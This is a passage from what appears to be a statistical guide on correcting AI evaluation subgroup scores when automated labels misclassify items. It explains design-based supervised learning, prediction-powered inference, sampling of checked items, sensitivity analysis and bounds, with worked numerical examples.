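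Correction can remove the bias caused by labelling errors, but it can't restore the information they destroyed. Wan, Titman and Jaki (2017), in *Subgroup analysis of treatment effects for misclassified biomarkers with time-to-event data*, simulated drug trials in which an imperfect test divided the patients into two subgroups. Their correction left little bias, but with 500 patients in each arm, the chance of detecting a modest difference in the drug's effect fell from 43% with a perfect test to 17% with a test that had 80% recall and 80% specificity. The estimates were about 75% more variable, so matching the perfect test's precision would take roughly three times as many patients.

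### Testing for differential error

The correction assumes that the model scores 50% on the intruders, as it does on everything else outside the slice. The evaluator can test this directly on the checked sample, because they know which of the 100 items are intruders and how the model did on them.

Suppose the 33 intruders are mostly thank-you emails and similar writing, and the model scores 60% on them. It must then also score 60% on the true members in the slice, so the 10-point gap first reported was correct, and the corrected gap is 50% too large.

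A score based on 33 intruders (items wrongly labelled as part of the slice) has a margin of error of about 17 points, which is too wide to tell 50% from 60%. Cutting the margin to 10 points would take nearly 100 intruders, or about 300 checked items from the slice. The evaluator should also compare the members the labeller missed with the ones it found, but usually has even fewer missed members than intruders.

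In this example, nondifferential error would make the labeller's precision about 73% on items the model got right and 59% on items it got wrong, because the model is more likely to answer true members of the subgroup correctly. Equal precision would therefore be evidence of differential error, though an evaluator could easily mistake it for a sign of nondifferential error.

### Using the checked items' scores

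Instead of assuming how the model scores on mislabelled items, an evaluator can measure it. Take the earlier "hard intruders" case, in which difficult questions from other subjects pulled down the medical score, and suppose the evaluation is ten times larger, with 2,000 questions labelled medical and 18,000 labelled other. People check one in ten of the first group and one in 40 of the second, so each checked question stands for ten or 40 questions:

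| | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled medical | 2,000 | 1,220 (61%) |
| Remove intruders (80 found in 200 checked, 32 of them answered correctly) | −800 | −320 |
| Add missed members (10 found in 450 checked, 4 of them answered correctly) | +400 | +160 |
| Corrected medical slice | 1,600 | 1,060 (66%) |

The simple formula would have lowered the medical score from 61% to 45%, when it should have raised it. The formula assumes a score of about 85% on the non-medical questions mislabeled as medical, as on other non-medical questions, but the actual score on them is 40%.

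Two closely related methods generalise this calculation. One is design-based supervised learning (DSL), which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced. For a slice score, it works like this:

1. Draw the checked sample at random, with a known chance of selection for every item.
2. Use the checked items to train a model that predicts true membership from the automated label, the tested model's score and any other useful features.
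3. Predict membership for every item. To keep an item's own reference label from influencing its prediction, split the data into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others. (Statisticians call this cross-fitting.)
4. For each checked item, add (reference label − prediction) / chance of being checked.
5. Use the resulting numbers as weights in the average score.

If the prediction is the automated label, a checked intruder gets a weight of 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.1 = −9, which cancels the weights of 1 on the nine unchecked intruders it represents. A checked missed member gets a weight of 40. The individual weights look odd, but their totals are right on average however badly the labeller performs. Better predictions make the result more precise, but its validity depends only on the random sampling and the reference labels.

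The other method is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It usually takes the automated labels as they are instead of training a new predictor. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, describe a particularly simple relative called Predict-Then-Debias:

corrected score = automated-label score on unchecked items + (reference-label score on checked items − automated-label score on checked items)

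If the three scores are 61%, 67% and 62%, the corrected score is 66%. A tuned version multiplies both automated-label scores by a weight estimated from the data. When the automated labels are nearly useless, this weight approaches zero and the method relies almost entirely on the checked items. To get a confidence interval, the evaluator resamples the data many times, recalculates the corrected score each time and takes the middle 95% of the results.

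In the medical example, the corrected score and the score from the checked items alone both have a 95% interval of about 56% to 76%. The automated labels don't narrow the interval, because 40% of the questions in the slice don't belong to the subgroup. Tuning the weight, or using DSL to predict membership from the label and the score together, narrows it only to about 57% to 75%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the ten subgroup members that the labels missed, each of which represents 40 questions.

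A common shortcut is to correct only the labels of the checked items. Baumann and colleagues compare this with other approaches and warn that it can leave bias from the remaining automated labels. Here it would raise the medical score only from 61% to 62%, because most of the mislabelled questions were never checked.

### Mislabelled groups and mislabelled outcomes

Researchers developed most of these methods for cases where the groups are known and a model labels the outcome, such as whether a speech is hostile. In a subgroup evaluation, the score is known but the group is uncertain, so a method needs to allow for errors in the independent variable, or "covariate", that defines the groups.

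*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) gives a version of DSL for this case that corrects the whole equation defining the result, which matters for regressions with several variables. Kluger and colleagues' method also allows errors in any subset of the variables. They warn that PPI++, a popular form of PPI, can fail when the covariates are predicted, because the function it minimises may no longer have a single lowest point. Its usual guarantee about confidence intervals then doesn't apply.

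Software needs the same check. ipd-tools' *Package ‘ipd’* (2025) describes an R package that offers several of these methods, but for data in which an algorithm has predicted the *outcomes*. Kluger and colleagues' method needs only a program that can calculate a slice's score and repeat the calculation on resampled data, not a special package.

An evaluator who wants only a slice score can also use outcome methods. The score is the share of all items that are both in the slice and answered correctly, divided by the share that are in the slice. Outcome methods can correct each share because each is an average of values that the reference labels reveal. The two estimates tend to rise and fall together, so the evaluator has to resample them as a pair to get the confidence interval.

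### How well the corrections work

Kluger and colleagues tested their method on data with errors in the covariates. In one experiment, they estimated how house prices vary with the brightness of an area's lights at night, using brightness and road density predicted from daytime satellite images. Each of 10,000 simulations had 40,000 data points, of which 1,500 had true measurements. Estimates from the uncorrected predictions consistently overstated the relationship. Estimates from the 1,500 complete points alone were right on average, but varied so much that some were further from the truth than the uncorrected estimates. The corrected estimates were approximately unbiased and varied less.

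*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared DSL with PPI on four sets of short English or German texts. Both methods beat a small expert-labelled sample on average. DSL did better than PPI overall, but its performance varied more across datasets. The study tested only errors in the outcome, so it is weaker evidence about subgroup labels.

In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) set out an econometric framework for measurement with automated labels. According to Camuffo and colleagues, the paper shows that combining automated labels with checked ones can give more precise estimates than using the checked ones alone, and that the gain grows with the automated labels' reliability.

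One easy improvement is to keep the labeller's probabilities. If a language model assigns one item a 55% probability of being medical and another 99%, recording both simply as "medical" discards potentially useful information. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) compared regressions that used the probabilities of every category with regressions that used only the most likely category. The probabilities came from GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B, which labelled news sentences, online comments and protest reports.

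| Correction | Comparisons in which probabilities did better | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 9 | Mixed |
| PPI-style | 9 of 9 | 3% to 21% |
| DSL-style | 9 of 9 | 0.6% to 4% |

The gain is smaller with DSL, perhaps because DSL already learns from the human labels how to interpret the automated ones. At small labelling budgets, this gain was equivalent to about 6% to 12% of the human labels for news sentences and protest reports, but it was sometimes zero for online comments. These models labelled the outcome, so the size of the gain may differ for subgroup labels, but saving the probabilities takes almost no effort.

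Using subgroup probabilities does not by itself correct the bias from uncertain subgroup membership, as the earlier results from weighting by probable race also showed. In a simulated example in *Valid and Efficient Two-Stage Latent Subgroup Analysis with Observational Data* (Luo, Guo and Gu, 2026), neither probabilities nor a larger dataset removed this bias.

Wang and Li also found that correction can make results less accurate. For the protest reports, the uncorrected labels from all three models gave typical errors of 3.4 to 4.1 percentage points, compared with 4.1 to 4.4 after DSL correction with 450 human labels. Correction replaces bias with random error, which increases the overall error when the bias is small. But an evaluator can't know that the bias is small without checking, and an uncorrected result has no valid confidence interval.

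### Vegetarians who eat meat

Epidemiologists often correct group labels with recall and specificity instead of precision and NPV. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* (Ghoreishi, Kurth and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter for a rare group. The study covered 11,180 American adults, 2.2% of whom described themselves as vegetarian. When interviewers asked about one or two specific days, 68% of the self-described vegetarians reported eating meat, poultry or fish. Measured against these food reports, the self-descriptions had 32% precision, 32% recall and 98% specificity.

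Ghoreishi and colleagues then compared vegetarians with other people on four health outcomes. These are the odds ratios for low bone density, where 1 means no difference:

| Method | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description, uncorrected | 1.11 | 0.76 to 1.63 |
| Food reports | 1.27 | 0.80 to 2.01 |
| Corrected, assuming nondifferential error | 2.16 | 1.06 to 4.94 |
| Corrected for differential error, using recall and specificity | 1.33 | 0.45 to 3.54 |
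| Corrected for differential error, using precision and NPV | 1.33 | 0.64 to 2.65 |

The third row would have been a striking finding, with an interval that excludes 1, but it depends on a false assumption, because the errors were differential for all four outcomes. For example, the published counts imply that self-description identified 36% of the vegetarians without depression but only 14% (four of 29) of those with it.

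The last two rows have the same central estimate, but the interval is narrower with precision and NPV. Recall and specificity can also produce impossible results, because the correction subtracts the expected number of false alarms:

true members = (labelled members − false-alarm rate × group size) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Of the 933 people with depression, 22 called themselves vegetarian. With a recall of 32% and a specificity of 98%, the formula gives about 11 true vegetarians, but with a specificity of 97.5% it gives minus four. When a group is this rare, the expected number of false positives can exceed the number of people labelled as members, so a tiny error in specificity makes the corrected count unusable.

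Correcting with precision and NPV avoids this problem because it only divides up people who have already been counted, so the result can't be negative. Among those with depression, 18% of the 22 self-described vegetarians and 2.7% of the other 911 people reported eating no meat, poultry or fish, which gives 4 + 25 = 29 people.

This advice applies when the checked sample comes from the same data as the result. Precision and NPV change with prevalence, so Ghoreishi and colleagues recommend recall and specificity when the rates come from another dataset. An evaluator who has only a developer's published error rates is in this position, and has to assume that the labeller identifies members and nonmembers as accurately in the new data as it did in the developer's.

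The food reports are also an imperfect reference. Eating chicken yesterday is strong evidence that someone isn't a strict vegetarian, but many meat eaters go a day or two without meat. So some of the "missed vegetarians" were probably not vegetarians, and the true recall may be higher than 32%.

### Drawing the sample

Camuffo and colleagues say that experts typically need to label 5% to 10% of a collection to correct results based on it. This may be enough for common categories, but it can be far too little for rare ones. If an evaluation has 10,000 items and the labeller puts 2% of them in a slice, a random 5% sample will have 500 items, of which only about ten will come from the slice. If seven of those ten truly belong there, the labeller's precision for the slice could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%.

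The uncertainty depends mostly on how many items people check, not on the share of the collection they check. It is better to sample items labelled as members and items labelled as nonmembers separately, and to choose how many of each to check. Checking 100 items labelled as members gives a margin of error for precision of at most 10 percentage points, and checking 400 gives at most 5.

Every slice reported in the results needs its own checked sample, because a labeller can be good at one category and poor at another. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, give similar advice about planned subgroup analyses. They also recommend keeping the checked items out of the labeller's prompt and training data, since the labeller would otherwise look more accurate than it is.

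Items wrongly left out of a subgroup are much harder to measure than items wrongly included, because they are scattered through a far larger group. Suppose people check 300 of the 9,800 items labelled as nonmembers and find no missed members. As many as 1% of the 9,800 items, or 98, could still be members, by a rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of items checked. Even if all 200 items labelled as members are correct, the subgroup could be missing 98 of its 298 true members, or about a third.

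If the model scores 75% on the members found and 40% on the missing third, its true score is 63%. Ruling out a loss of more than a tenth of the members would take checking about 1,300 items labeled as nonmembers and finding no members among them. The negative predictive value (NPV) would be at least 99% whether a third or a tenth of the members were missing, so a high NPV doesn't show that a rare slice is nearly complete.

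Evaluators can find more misses for the same effort by checking items that are more likely to be misses. The labeller's probabilities, a second labeller or a broad keyword search can help identify them. For instance, if 980 of the 9,800 items seem doubtful and contain 88 of the 98 misses, checking 200 doubtful items will find about 18 misses, while checking 300 random items from the whole group would find about three.

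Some of the other 8,820 items still need checking, because they contain the labeller's high-confidence mistakes. If people check 100 of them and find no misses, the miss rate there could still be 3%, or about 260 items. Targeted sampling therefore gives a better estimate when the doubtful items contain most of the misses, but it gives no stronger guarantee that they do. It also requires the evaluator to record each item's chance of selection and use it in the correction. Items that staff happened to notice can help improve the labeller but don't belong in the estimate.

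To detect differential error, the evaluator can also sample right and wrong answers separately. This is easy with one tested model. With several, a single random sample within each label group is simpler. For subject labels, the same checked questions can be used for all the models, which keeps the amount of human checking fairly small. Labels such as "suspects a test" require a separate sample of each model's transcripts.

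### When there is no checked sample

An evaluator using someone else's published results may have no way to check the labels. They can instead use sensitivity analysis, which epidemiologists also call quantitative bias analysis, to calculate how the result would change under different plausible error rates. For example, if the observed gap is 10 points, precision is between 50% and 90%, and NPV is between 98% and 100%, then the true gap is between about 11 and 21 points, assuming the error is nondifferential.

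A fuller version gives each error rate a range of values and a probability for each value. A computer draws a set of rates, corrects the result, adds random sampling error and repeats the process. Ghoreishi and colleagues did this 100,000 times for each result and reported the median and the middle 95% of the corrected results. This interval can be no more reliable than the ranges chosen for the error rates, even though it looks like an ordinary confidence interval. If the analysis allows only nondifferential error, for example, the corrected gap can never be smaller than the observed one.

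It is often more useful to work out what would have to be true for the conclusion to be wrong. In the original medical example, the model scored 61% on the labelled slice and 84% on everything else, and the label's precision was 60%. For the model to be equally good at medicine, it would have to score about 26% on the non-medical questions in the slice. A reader may reasonably doubt that these questions are that much harder than non-medical questions elsewhere. This calculation doesn't account for medical questions that the label missed, and a large number of easy ones could still change the conclusion.

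Bounds give the full range of results that the data allow. Suppose 120 of the 200 questions labelled medical really are medical, and the model answered 122 of the 200 correctly. It might have answered all 120 medical questions correctly, or all 80 mislabelled questions and only 42 of the medical ones. Its score on these 120 medical questions could therefore be anywhere from 35% to 100%. With 95% precision, the range would shrink to between 59% and 64%, so bounds can be informative when the labels are good.

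Modest assumptions can also narrow the range. If the intruders' score is between 40% and 85%, the medical score is between 45% and 75%. In *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification*, Venkataramani, Manski and Mullahy (2025) suggest bounds of this kind for a related problem, in which a study and its readers classify people differently and neither classification is the "true" one. A hospital that defines "medical" differently from the benchmark has this problem even if the labeller made no mistakes. Venkataramani and colleagues find the bounds can be wide, and recommend a bridging period in which people collect labels under both definitions. A benchmark's publisher could label a sample of its questions under both definitions.

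Egami and Shin offer an alternative that uses at least three imperfect labellers and no reference labels. Like Zhu and colleagues' method for weak proxies, it estimates error rates from the pattern of agreement among labellers. But the labellers' mistakes need to be independent only among items with the same true label and similar observed features, such as the length or difficulty of the text. They also provide statistical tests that can detect some violations of this assumption when there are more than three labellers.

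Shared errors are still a weakness, because the method treats agreement as accuracy. Adjusting for the features of the text may help if every model makes more errors on long questions, but it can't help if every model labels questions about sick dogs as medicine, since the labels don't disagree. Egami and Shin point to work by Chen, Rambachan and Tamer that allows any amount of shared error. That method needs outside information about each labeller's accuracy, and it gives bounds instead of a single estimate.

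### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | Main assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the formula | Precision and NPV | Nondifferential error | Can move a score in the wrong direction |
| Checked items only | A random checked sample | Correct reference labels | Wide intervals |
| DSL or PPI | A random checked sample and automated labels for every item | Correct reference labels | Little gain if the labels are poor, and unreliable intervals if few true members are checked |
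| Several labellers | Three or more sets of labels | Errors independent after adjustment | Mistakes shared error for accuracy |
| Sensitivity analysis | Plausible error rates | The true rates lie within the chosen ranges | Gives false confidence if the ranges are too narrow |
| Bounds | Precision, or a lower limit on it | Few or none | Often too wide to settle the question |

When a random checked sample is available, the second and third methods are usually the best choices because they require no assumption about how the labeller's errors relate to the scores. Kluger and colleagues note that older corrections, such as regression calibration, still rely on the assumption of nondifferential error, even when a checked sample could show that it is false. Multiple imputation, another standard method, avoids that assumption but relies on a statistical model of the missing labels. Kluger and colleagues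 cite experiments in which its 95% intervals contained the truth less than 80% of the time.

Every method that uses reference labels inherits their mistakes, which can be serious for a rare slice. Suppose the labeller missed no members, but a person checking 300 of the 9,800 items labelled as nonmembers wrongly calls 1% of the 300 members. That person will report about three misses, each standing for about 33 items, so the correction will add about 98 nonexistent members to a slice of 200. A second person should therefore review every reported miss, and also a random selection of the other checked items to find misses the first person overlooked.

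*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) describes a method for projects that can afford only a few expert decisions. Ordinary annotators label the checked sample, and an expert makes the final decision on a random part of it. The method uses the expert's decisions to correct the annotators' labels throughout the sample, then uses the corrected labels to correct the automated ones. In experiments with artificial data and Wikipedia comments, its typical error was 10% to 17% lower than with the expert's labels alone, provided the annotators' labels contained useful information. These experiments tested outcome labels, so the method's benefit for subgroup labels is less certain.

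The method allows the expert to concentrate on items where the annotators disagree, but some items where they agree must also have a chance of being selected. Many projects send only disagreements to an expert, so they never discover when two annotators have made the same mistake.

DSL and PPI are rarely worth the trouble for small slices. DSL has to train its predictor on the checked items, and both methods rely on large-sample approximations for their confidence intervals. If the checked sample contains only a dozen true members, those intervals may be far too narrow. When the labeller has put only 200 items in a slice, people can read all of them and remove the ones that don't belong. The evaluator then only has to estimate the missed members, and can use the rest of the budget to look for them.
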